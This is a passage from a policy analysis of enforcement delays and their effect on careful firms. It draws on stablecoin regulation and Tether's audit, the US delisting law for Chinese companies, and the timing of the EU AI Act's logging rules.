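EconoTimes' *Stablecoins Exceed $305 Billion* (2026) gives a figure more favourable to Circle. USDC makes up more than 95% of the observable value of the EU's electronic money tokens, the legal category that covers dollar stablecoins. USDT is not authorised as an electronic money token, so the figure mostly shows that USDC has no serious competitor among the permitted coins. Europeans can still hold USDT in their own digital wallets, and nobody seems to have counted how many do.

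Worldwide, Tether's share fell from about 67% at the end of 2024 to 61% a year later, and USDC's rose by about four points. The EU's rules may have contributed a little, but European trading is too small to explain most of the shift. Neither share has moved much since.

### American rules and a first audit

The United States passed its first federal law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets for every coin. They must publish their reserves each month and have an accounting firm check the report. Those with more than $50 billion of coins must also publish audited annual accounts. As passed, the law takes effect by January 2027, and from July 2028 exchanges may not offer Americans a coin whose issuer doesn't qualify.

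USDT would not qualify under the American law with its present reserves. Corporate bonds, gold, Bitcoin, secured loans and other investments made up nearly 24% of them in December 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics. Those assets were worth about $46 billion, while Tether put its surplus of reserves over liabilities at $6.3 billion, so a fall of about 14% in their value would eliminate the surplus. Gold and Bitcoin can fall that far in a few months, though bonds and well-secured loans rarely do. Tether responded to the law by announcing a separate coin for Americans, USAT, in September 2025, which lets it follow the American rules without changing USDT's reserves.

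Tether also got its first full audit in 2026. For years it had published quarterly attestations, in which an accountant confirms the reserves on a single date. It said the big accounting firms would not take it on because they feared for their reputations. Garcia (2026) reported in March that Tether had signed one of the four largest firms. On 13 August, five and a half years after the New York settlement, KPMG gave a clean opinion on Tether's 2025 accounts, according to *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026).

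Investors seem to have had more to do with this than customers or regulators. Tether wanted to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, and some investors declined because there was no audit. Investors who buy part of the company for years care what backs its coin, even if people who hold the coin for a week may not.

Tether has not published the audit report, so outsiders still can't read the accounts, though they can now be fairly sure that Tether had the money to back USDT at the end of 2025. Roberts (2026), in *Tether has the gold*, writes that the audit should end the old suspicion that USDT had no backing, and puts the surplus at $6.8 billion. Pratt, in *Tether Completes First Big Four Audit*, notes that this surplus has shrunk since the audited year.

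### Tether's defence

According to Blockworks' *Tether Settles with CFTC for $42.5M*, Tether maintained in 2021 that its coins had always been fully backed, though not always in cash. That defense doesn't answer the CFTC's main finding, since Tether had told customers it held ordinary currency.

Tether's better argument is that it has always honored redemptions. Chief executive Paolo Ardoino points out that it has met large ones without halting withdrawals (Coin360, 2026). The hardest test came in 2022, after the collapse of TerraUSD, a rival stablecoin without conventional reserves. USDT's supply fell from about $83 billion in May to about $66 billion in July, so Tether paid out roughly a fifth of its reserves in two months, which it could not have faked with paperwork. USDC has better disclosures, but it stopped redemptions for a weekend.

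Paying a fifth of the holders shows that a fifth of the reserves was easy to sell, but it is weaker evidence about the rest. Silicon Valley Bank also met every withdrawal until it no longer could. Tether makes runs harder because it redeems coins only for verified customers, with a $100,000 minimum and a fee. In Ahmed and colleagues' terms, that is a high cost of cashing in, and most holders can only sell their coins to someone else.

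Ardoino attributes USDT's growth to people outside the United States who want dollars and can't rely on their banks. Tether claims more than 650 million users, most of them in regions such as Africa and South America, according to Roberts. People there probably choose the coin that local traders accept, which is usually USDT. This seems to be the best explanation of Tether's lead, and it has little to do with audits. Some users surely prefer an issuer that authorities find hard to reach, but there is no good estimate of how many.

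The clean audit has not visibly made holders more likely to keep their coins. In the 30 days to 12 November 2026, the whole market shrank, and holders cashed in a net $8.3 billion of USDT, about 4.5% of the total. USDC's supply fell by about 4.1%.

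## When enforcement must arrive for careful firms to survive

Tether remained the largest stablecoin for the nearly five years between its first false claim and the settlement that required it to publish its reserves. The other cases range from disputes in which nobody broke a rule to conduct that lasted more than nine years. Where nobody has measured the overhead, the table uses the earlier worked examples and marks them as such.

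| Case | Size of the overhead | Who gained share, and of what | Enforcement lag | What happened to careful firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's log rule | Storage for a fraction of a cent per million tokens, plus customers put off | Anthropic, whose lead among Ramp's paying businesses grew from 2.1 to 4.2 points | None, as nobody broke a rule | Anthropic and OpenAI both kept growing |
| Disclosure by AI developers | At most about 6 cents of a 44-cent price gap per million tokens | Open-weight models, from 31% to 78% of OpenRouter's tokens | None, as disclosure was mostly voluntary | Anthropic took 55% of companies' API spending |
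| EU AI Act | 13% of first-year sales for a €2 million firm, 0.5% for a €50 million firm | Nobody can tell yet | 16 months so far for general-purpose models | Firms that prepared early paid for 16 extra months |
| GDPR | 0.6% of production costs for software firms | Google, from 28.8% to 31.9% of websites' vendor links in the first week | 31 months for cookies | Unmeasured |
| Mortgages | Hardly visible in interest rates | Non-banks, from about 30% to 50% of new home loans | None for most, as the lighter rules were legal | Banks survived but gave up much of the business |
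| Food delivery | 9% of a €20 order (example) | Glovo, with 53.8% of the market against Just Eat's 14.5% | More than nine years | Just Eat survived, and Uber Eats stopped employing riders for four years |
| Drug factories | 1 cent on a 4-cent pill (example), plus time lost before filing | Ranbaxy, with 42% of the Lipitor market in early 2012 | At least 65 months | Unmeasured |
| Stablecoins | Unmeasured | USDC, from 10% to 24% of all dollar coins | 57 months | Circle survived a run, with help from a government guarantee |

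### Slow sanctions and customers who stayed put

Google, Tether, Ranbaxy and Glovo all broke rules, or did so in the view of at least some authorities, before they were sanctioned. The median lag across the four is about five years. This makes enforcement look faster than it is, because it leaves out firms that have not been caught.

None of the careful firms in these cases demonstrably closed because a careless one took its customers, but such closures would be easy to miss. A generic drug maker that filed a week after Ranbaxy, or a news site that lost half its advertising income, leaves little trace when it gives up, and researchers mostly followed large firms. Just Eat also had a special advantage, since restaurants delivered most of its orders themselves.

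Much depended on what buyers stood to lose from a careless seller. Websites were liable for their vendors' mistakes, so they stayed with vendors they knew. Diners and investors in guaranteed mortgages had little to lose. Patients had good reason to care about Ranbaxy's test results but couldn't see them.

Customers rarely went back after a sanction or a change in the rules. Glovo kept its lead, the non-banks kept most of their loans, and few of the Europeans who stopped trading USDT seem to have moved to USDC. These cases give regulators little reason to expect a late sanction to restore the earlier market shares.

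### Two conditions

A careless firm stops when carelessness no longer pays. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. For a firm that may face a sanction years later, the sanction deters if

p × F ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ > G,

where p is the chance of a sanction, F its size, T the number of years before it arrives, r the yearly interest rate and G the gain from skipping the overhead, valued at the start.

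Delay hurts twice, because the fine is worth less and the gain has had longer to build up. If carelessness brings in g a year until the sanction, the fine must exceed

(g ÷ p) × ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1) ÷ r.

With 10% interest and an even chance of being caught, the fine must equal two years' gain if it comes after one year, 6.6 years' gain after three and 12.2 years' gain after five.

In this formula, doubling the chance of a sanction does as much as doubling its size. Becker mentions that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance matters more. For firms, another reason to favour raising the chance is that a fine can't take more than the firm owns. Small non-banks kept making FHA loans under a law that deterred JPMorgan from making them.

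A careful firm can run out of money before a regulator imposes a fine, even if that fine would in theory be large enough to deter careless rivals. The firm survives only if its losses before the sanction stay below its reserves plus whatever investors will still lend it, and if enough customers are then able and willing to switch back for it to cover its fixed costs.

### A market of 1,000

Suppose customers spend 1,000 a year in a market that two firms split equally. The careful firm keeps 40% of its sales after direct costs and has fixed costs of 150, so it starts with a profit of 50 a year. It has no savings. Each year it loses another 50 of sales to its careless rival. Its profits over the next five years are 30, 10, −10, −30 and −50, so it has used up everything it earned by the end of year four.

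By the end of year three, the rival has made 300 in extra sales, worth 120 at the same margin, and saved 36 by skipping an overhead of 2% of its sales. A fine of 3% of that year's turnover is 19.5, an eighth of the rival's total gain of 156.

| Sanction at the end of year | Careful firm's sales | Its accumulated profit | Rival's accumulated gain | Fine of 3% of turnover | Fine needed to cancel the gain | Lost sales that must return for the careful firm to break even |
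|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 30 | 31 | 16.5 | 6% of turnover | None |
| 2 | 400 | 40 | 83 | 18 | 14% | None |
| 3 | 350 | 30 | 156 | 19.5 | 24% | 17% |
| 4 | 300 | 0 | 250 | 21 | 36% | 38% |
| 5 | 250 | −50 | 365 | 22.5 | 49% | 50% |

The sixth column gives the fines for a rival that is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were 50%, the fines would double, to 48% of turnover in year three.

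If enforcement arrives after two years, the careful firm can survive its losses even if no customers return. If it arrives after three, the firm would lose 10 a year with no returning customers and could last three more years, but it would make a profit of 20 if it regained half its lost sales. If it arrives after five, the firm would only break even after regaining half its lost sales, leaving it no profit to repay its debt of 50.

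The example's assumptions favor the claim that carelessness wins customers. A rival that saves 2% would rarely take five points of the market each year, and in most of the eight cases other factors explained more of the shift. The careful firm could also last until the end of year five by cutting its fixed costs from 150 to 140.

It could also stop being careful. Dropping the overhead in year three would save it 7, most of that year's loss of 10. Uber Eats made much the same choice in Spain in 2022.

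A fine based on worldwide turnover looks more effective if the rival also sells in other markets. If this market made up only an eighth of the rival's sales, a fine of 3% of its total turnover in year three would cancel the whole gain.

### The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act

An American law on audit inspections is the clearest case of a threat that worked before anyone had to carry it out. Since 2002, firms that audit companies listed in the United States have had to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). China refused to let the inspectors in, citing national security, according to Accounting Today's *U.S. speeds up timeline in delisting threat for Chinese companies*. Chinese companies could therefore raise money from American investors without a check that their competitors for that money had to accept. Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024), in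 *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, put the value of the several hundred Chinese companies listed in the United States at about $1 trillion.

President Trump signed the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* on 18 December 2020. It requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to identify companies whose auditors the PCAOB can't fully inspect because a foreign authority prevents it. After three such years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the company's shares, both on exchanges and over the counter. The company can end the ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. If the problem then recurs for even one year, the SEC must ban trading again for at least five years.

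In June 2021 the Senate voted unanimously to shorten the countdown from three years to two, though the House had yet to agree (Flook, 2021, *Senate Passes Bill to Accelerate Delisting Deadline for U.S.-Listed Chinese Companies*). That December the SEC adopted its final rules for identifying companies and banning trading, which its chair announced (Gensler, 2021). The PCAOB also formally found in 2021 that the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were obstructing it. The first bans could have come in 2024, or in 2023 under the shorter countdown.

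China softened its position in April 2022, after a stand-off of more than a decade, according to Orrick (2022). The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes the later steps. The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August that let the inspectors choose which firms and audits to examine, read the complete audit papers and question anyone involved. More than 30 staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing the agreement at two accounting firms. They chose eight audits, including some audits of large state-owned companies, which China had previously kept off limits. On 15 December 2022, three days before the Act's second anniversary, the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction.

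The shorter countdown became law on 29 December, two weeks later, according to the SEC's *Staff Statement on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. Its passage can't have produced the access, although the Senate's vote had made it a real possibility for 18 months.

The inspections found serious gaps in the evidence behind all four audits inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC in Hong Kong. The PCAOB described such rates as usual for first inspections. Its staff had chosen the audits partly for their risk, so the results don't represent Chinese audits in general.

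The board's chair said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports her, and the deterrence condition helps explain why the leverage worked. The SEC had to impose the ban, so a sanction was almost certain if nothing changed. If losing their American listings had cut the value of those companies by even 5%, their owners would have lost $50 billion. Letting inspectors read audit papers was a small burden in comparison, though China also had to set aside its security objections. Nobody had to prove fraud, because the sanction depended only on whether inspectors could get access.

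Some companies got around the inspections. In August 2022, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, said they would leave the New York exchange but kept their listings in Hong Kong and mainland China, Dawn reported. Global Finance's *Chinese Companies Switch Auditors To Avoid Delisting* reports that 24 of the 174 companies the SEC had identified changed auditors after 2022, 15 of them to firms in the United States or Singapore. Donley, Jiang and Reichelt's *Do Chinese Firms Respond to U.S. Regulation with Compliance Shopping?* found a similar shift between 2018 and 2022, and some evidence that the quality of financial reporting fell. Auditors that are easier to inspect may know less about the Chinese businesses they audit.

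Fried and Groswald Ozery think the Act is more likely to harm American investors than to help them. Insiders can hide fraud from an inspected auditor, and American courts can't easily reach people or assets in China. If China shuts inspectors out again, forced delistings would push down the price of shares that Americans own. Fried and Groswald Ozery would rather bar new listings from countries that block inspections. Their argument about fraud is strong, but the Act achieved its narrower aim of getting inspectors in.

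The agreement still holds despite some distrust. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming it (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The PCAOB's chairman went to Shanghai in October to watch inspections (China Economic Review, 2026, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*).

### What each tool does for the careful firm

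The table compares enforcement tools after three years in the same market of 1,000, assuming the authorities are certain to win. The interim order lets the rival keep the customers it has already gained but stops it gaining more. In the last row, the careful firm loses customers half as fast.

| Tool | Rival's gain after three years | Careful firm's accumulated profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 30 |
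| Fine of 3% of turnover | 136.5 | 30 |
| Back payment of the overhead it skipped | 120 | 30 |
| Confiscation of the whole gain | 0 | 30 |
| Damages to the careful firm for its lost margin | 36 | 150 |
| Interim order after one year | 71 | 90 |
| Half of customers refuse to buy without records | 93 | 90 |

Fines, back payments and confiscation do not compensate a careful firm for harm a rival has already done to it, because the money goes to someone else. These penalties protect the firm only if they deter the rival beforehand.

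**Confiscation and back payments.** Back payments are easier to calculate than confiscation, since labour authorities, for instance, know what an employer should have paid in contributions. But back payments let the rival keep the profit on the customers it won, which is more than three-quarters of its gain in the example. An AI provider that kept no logs also doesn't obviously owe anyone a back payment.

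Confiscation takes that profit too, but someone has to work out how large it was. Just Eat couldn't prove how much Glovo had saved because Glovo held the records. A regulator with the power to demand those records would be better able to prove it. It would also have to take more than the gain, because otherwise a rival with an even chance of escaping would still expect to keep half. Triple damages under the False Claims Act allow for the chance of escape, but they also drove banks out of FHA lending.

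**Interim orders and market removal.** An order to stop while the case continues is the only public sanction in the table that leaves the careful firm better off. Courts can be wary of such orders, and an appeals court suspended California's order against Uber and Lyft. An order can also be too narrow, like the FDA's freeze on new drugs from one Ranbaxy plant.

Removing the rival from the market would cost it 200 a year in margin on its original sales, far more than any fine in the example. Removal works quickly when a few intermediaries control access, as stock exchanges do for shares and crypto exchanges do for coins. But regulators come under pressure when customers depend on the product, as the FDA did over Ranbaxy's cholesterol drug. The threat of removal is therefore most believable early, before carrying it out would hurt many customers.

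Exemptions by size help small careful firms that lose customers to large careful ones because of fixed costs. But if an exemption covers logs as well as paperwork, the exempt firm's customers may never find out what went wrong. Exempting small firms only from certificates and quality manuals would remove most of the cost, since logging is cheap.

Customers can require records without waiting for a regulator. If a government department or a bank writes this condition into its next contract, the careless provider loses the sale immediately. In the example, this helps the careful firm as much as an interim order does.

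Burnat and Davidson show why the conditions buyers set shouldn't be the only check on vendors. In their model, a vendor's effort to prevent harm depends on the size of the penalty and on how much evidence reaches someone who can impose it. In their numerical example, preventing all harm takes an evidence score of 0.60. The records the customer demands provide 0.18, and independent audits must provide the other 0.42, however hard it is for the customer to switch vendors.

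They therefore regard independent audit rights as the strongest single tool, although an audit adds little if the vendor controls its scope. Mandatory incident reports also help if they are complete and someone follows up on them. Liability for the harm itself, which doesn't depend on the vendor's logs, would help too. The EU currently has no such rule for AI. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, and the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, still requires the victim to prove a defect, damage and a link between them.

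Burnat and Davidson also recommend making it easier to switch providers. This could help or hurt the careful firm's survival, because customers can return to it more easily after a sanction but could also leave it more easily beforehand.

A safe harbour protects a firm from penalties if it followed a named procedure in good faith. One might have kept some banks in FHA lending. Under the AI Act, a safe harbour could spare a company that built its quality system on a draft standard from having to rebuild it immediately if the final version differs. This would remove part of the risk of complying early, but it wouldn't pay for the early firm's extra upkeep. The safe harbour must also expire, or companies would keep following an old draft that no longer prevents harm.

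### The case against acting early

A regulator that moves quickly may punish firms for failing to meet a requirement that nobody has defined yet. The EU avoided this risk by postponing its high-risk rules. Early enforcement can also be mistaken. If a court wrongly stopped the careful firm in the example from selling for six months while it still had all its customers, the firm would lose 100 in margin, or two years' profit.

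Early sanctions tend to fall on the most visible firms, as in the FHA cases, which gives AI providers a reason to keep fewer logs. Such sanctions can also scare customers away from small, careful suppliers, as tougher cookie enforcement seems to have done.

These objections are strong against early fines for poor quality but much weaker against an early demand to see records. A regulator doesn't need a finished accuracy standard to establish that a company has no logs, just as the PCAOB didn't need to show that any Chinese accounts were false. Penalising firms that refuse to produce records also reverses the incentive that worries critics, because the firm with the fullest records has the least to fear from the first request. The rule would still need to specify which records to keep, and to accept logs held by customers so that firms can keep promises such as zero data retention.

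### Eight months or sixteen

Market shares in AI can move much faster than in the example. By Menlo's figures, Anthropic's share of companies' API spending rose 15 points in a year and Google's fell 12. The careful firm above loses five points a year. If it lost 15, each year of the example would take four months, so the firm would start losing money after eight months and have nothing left after 16. A fine of 3% of turnover after one year would be 18, about a third of the rival's gain of 52.

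A small careful developer needs a sanction within about eight months to survive if its lost customers don't come back. If the sanction takes 16 months, the developer survives only if 38% of its lost sales return at once. None of the four sanctions imposed in the other markets came within 16 months. Large developers are in much less danger because investors have been willing to fund them through heavy losses.

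AI customers can return to a careful developer fairly easily, since many already pay several providers or use a gateway that offers dozens of models. Late enforcement should therefore do less lasting damage than in markets where switching is harder, provided the careful developer is still in business.

The AI Act's timetable is too slow for general-purpose models, because the AI Office could not enforce the duties for their first 12 months. If it could have demanded records from the first day of a duty, it would have had time to act. The law could then bar a provider that doesn't produce its records within a short period, perhaps 60 days, from taking on new customers in the EU until it does. The American audit law suggests that such a deadline can work, since China reached an agreement less than nine months after the SEC issued its final rules. China agreed because of the threat of losing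 a market, and the AI Office can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

A fine can be the main deterrent for only some developers. If a company skips safeguards only in Europe and sells little there, a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover would probably exceed its gain. If it skips them everywhere, the fine is too small to deter it, and European authorities would need to confiscate its gains or keep the model off the market.

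Customers for hiring or credit software may take years to change supplier, so the original timetable of two to four years is more realistic there, though small companies have less money in reserve. The evidence favours keeping the 2 December 2027 date, because a second postponement would again reward companies that waited. It also favours applying the logging duty to systems already on sale by then, which the present law mostly exempts. Logs depend less on the unfinished standards than accuracy tests do.

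Keeping a provider out of the market would do little about open-weight models that companies run themselves. But a regulator or a large customer can require those companies to keep logs, and that requirement could apply from the next contract.
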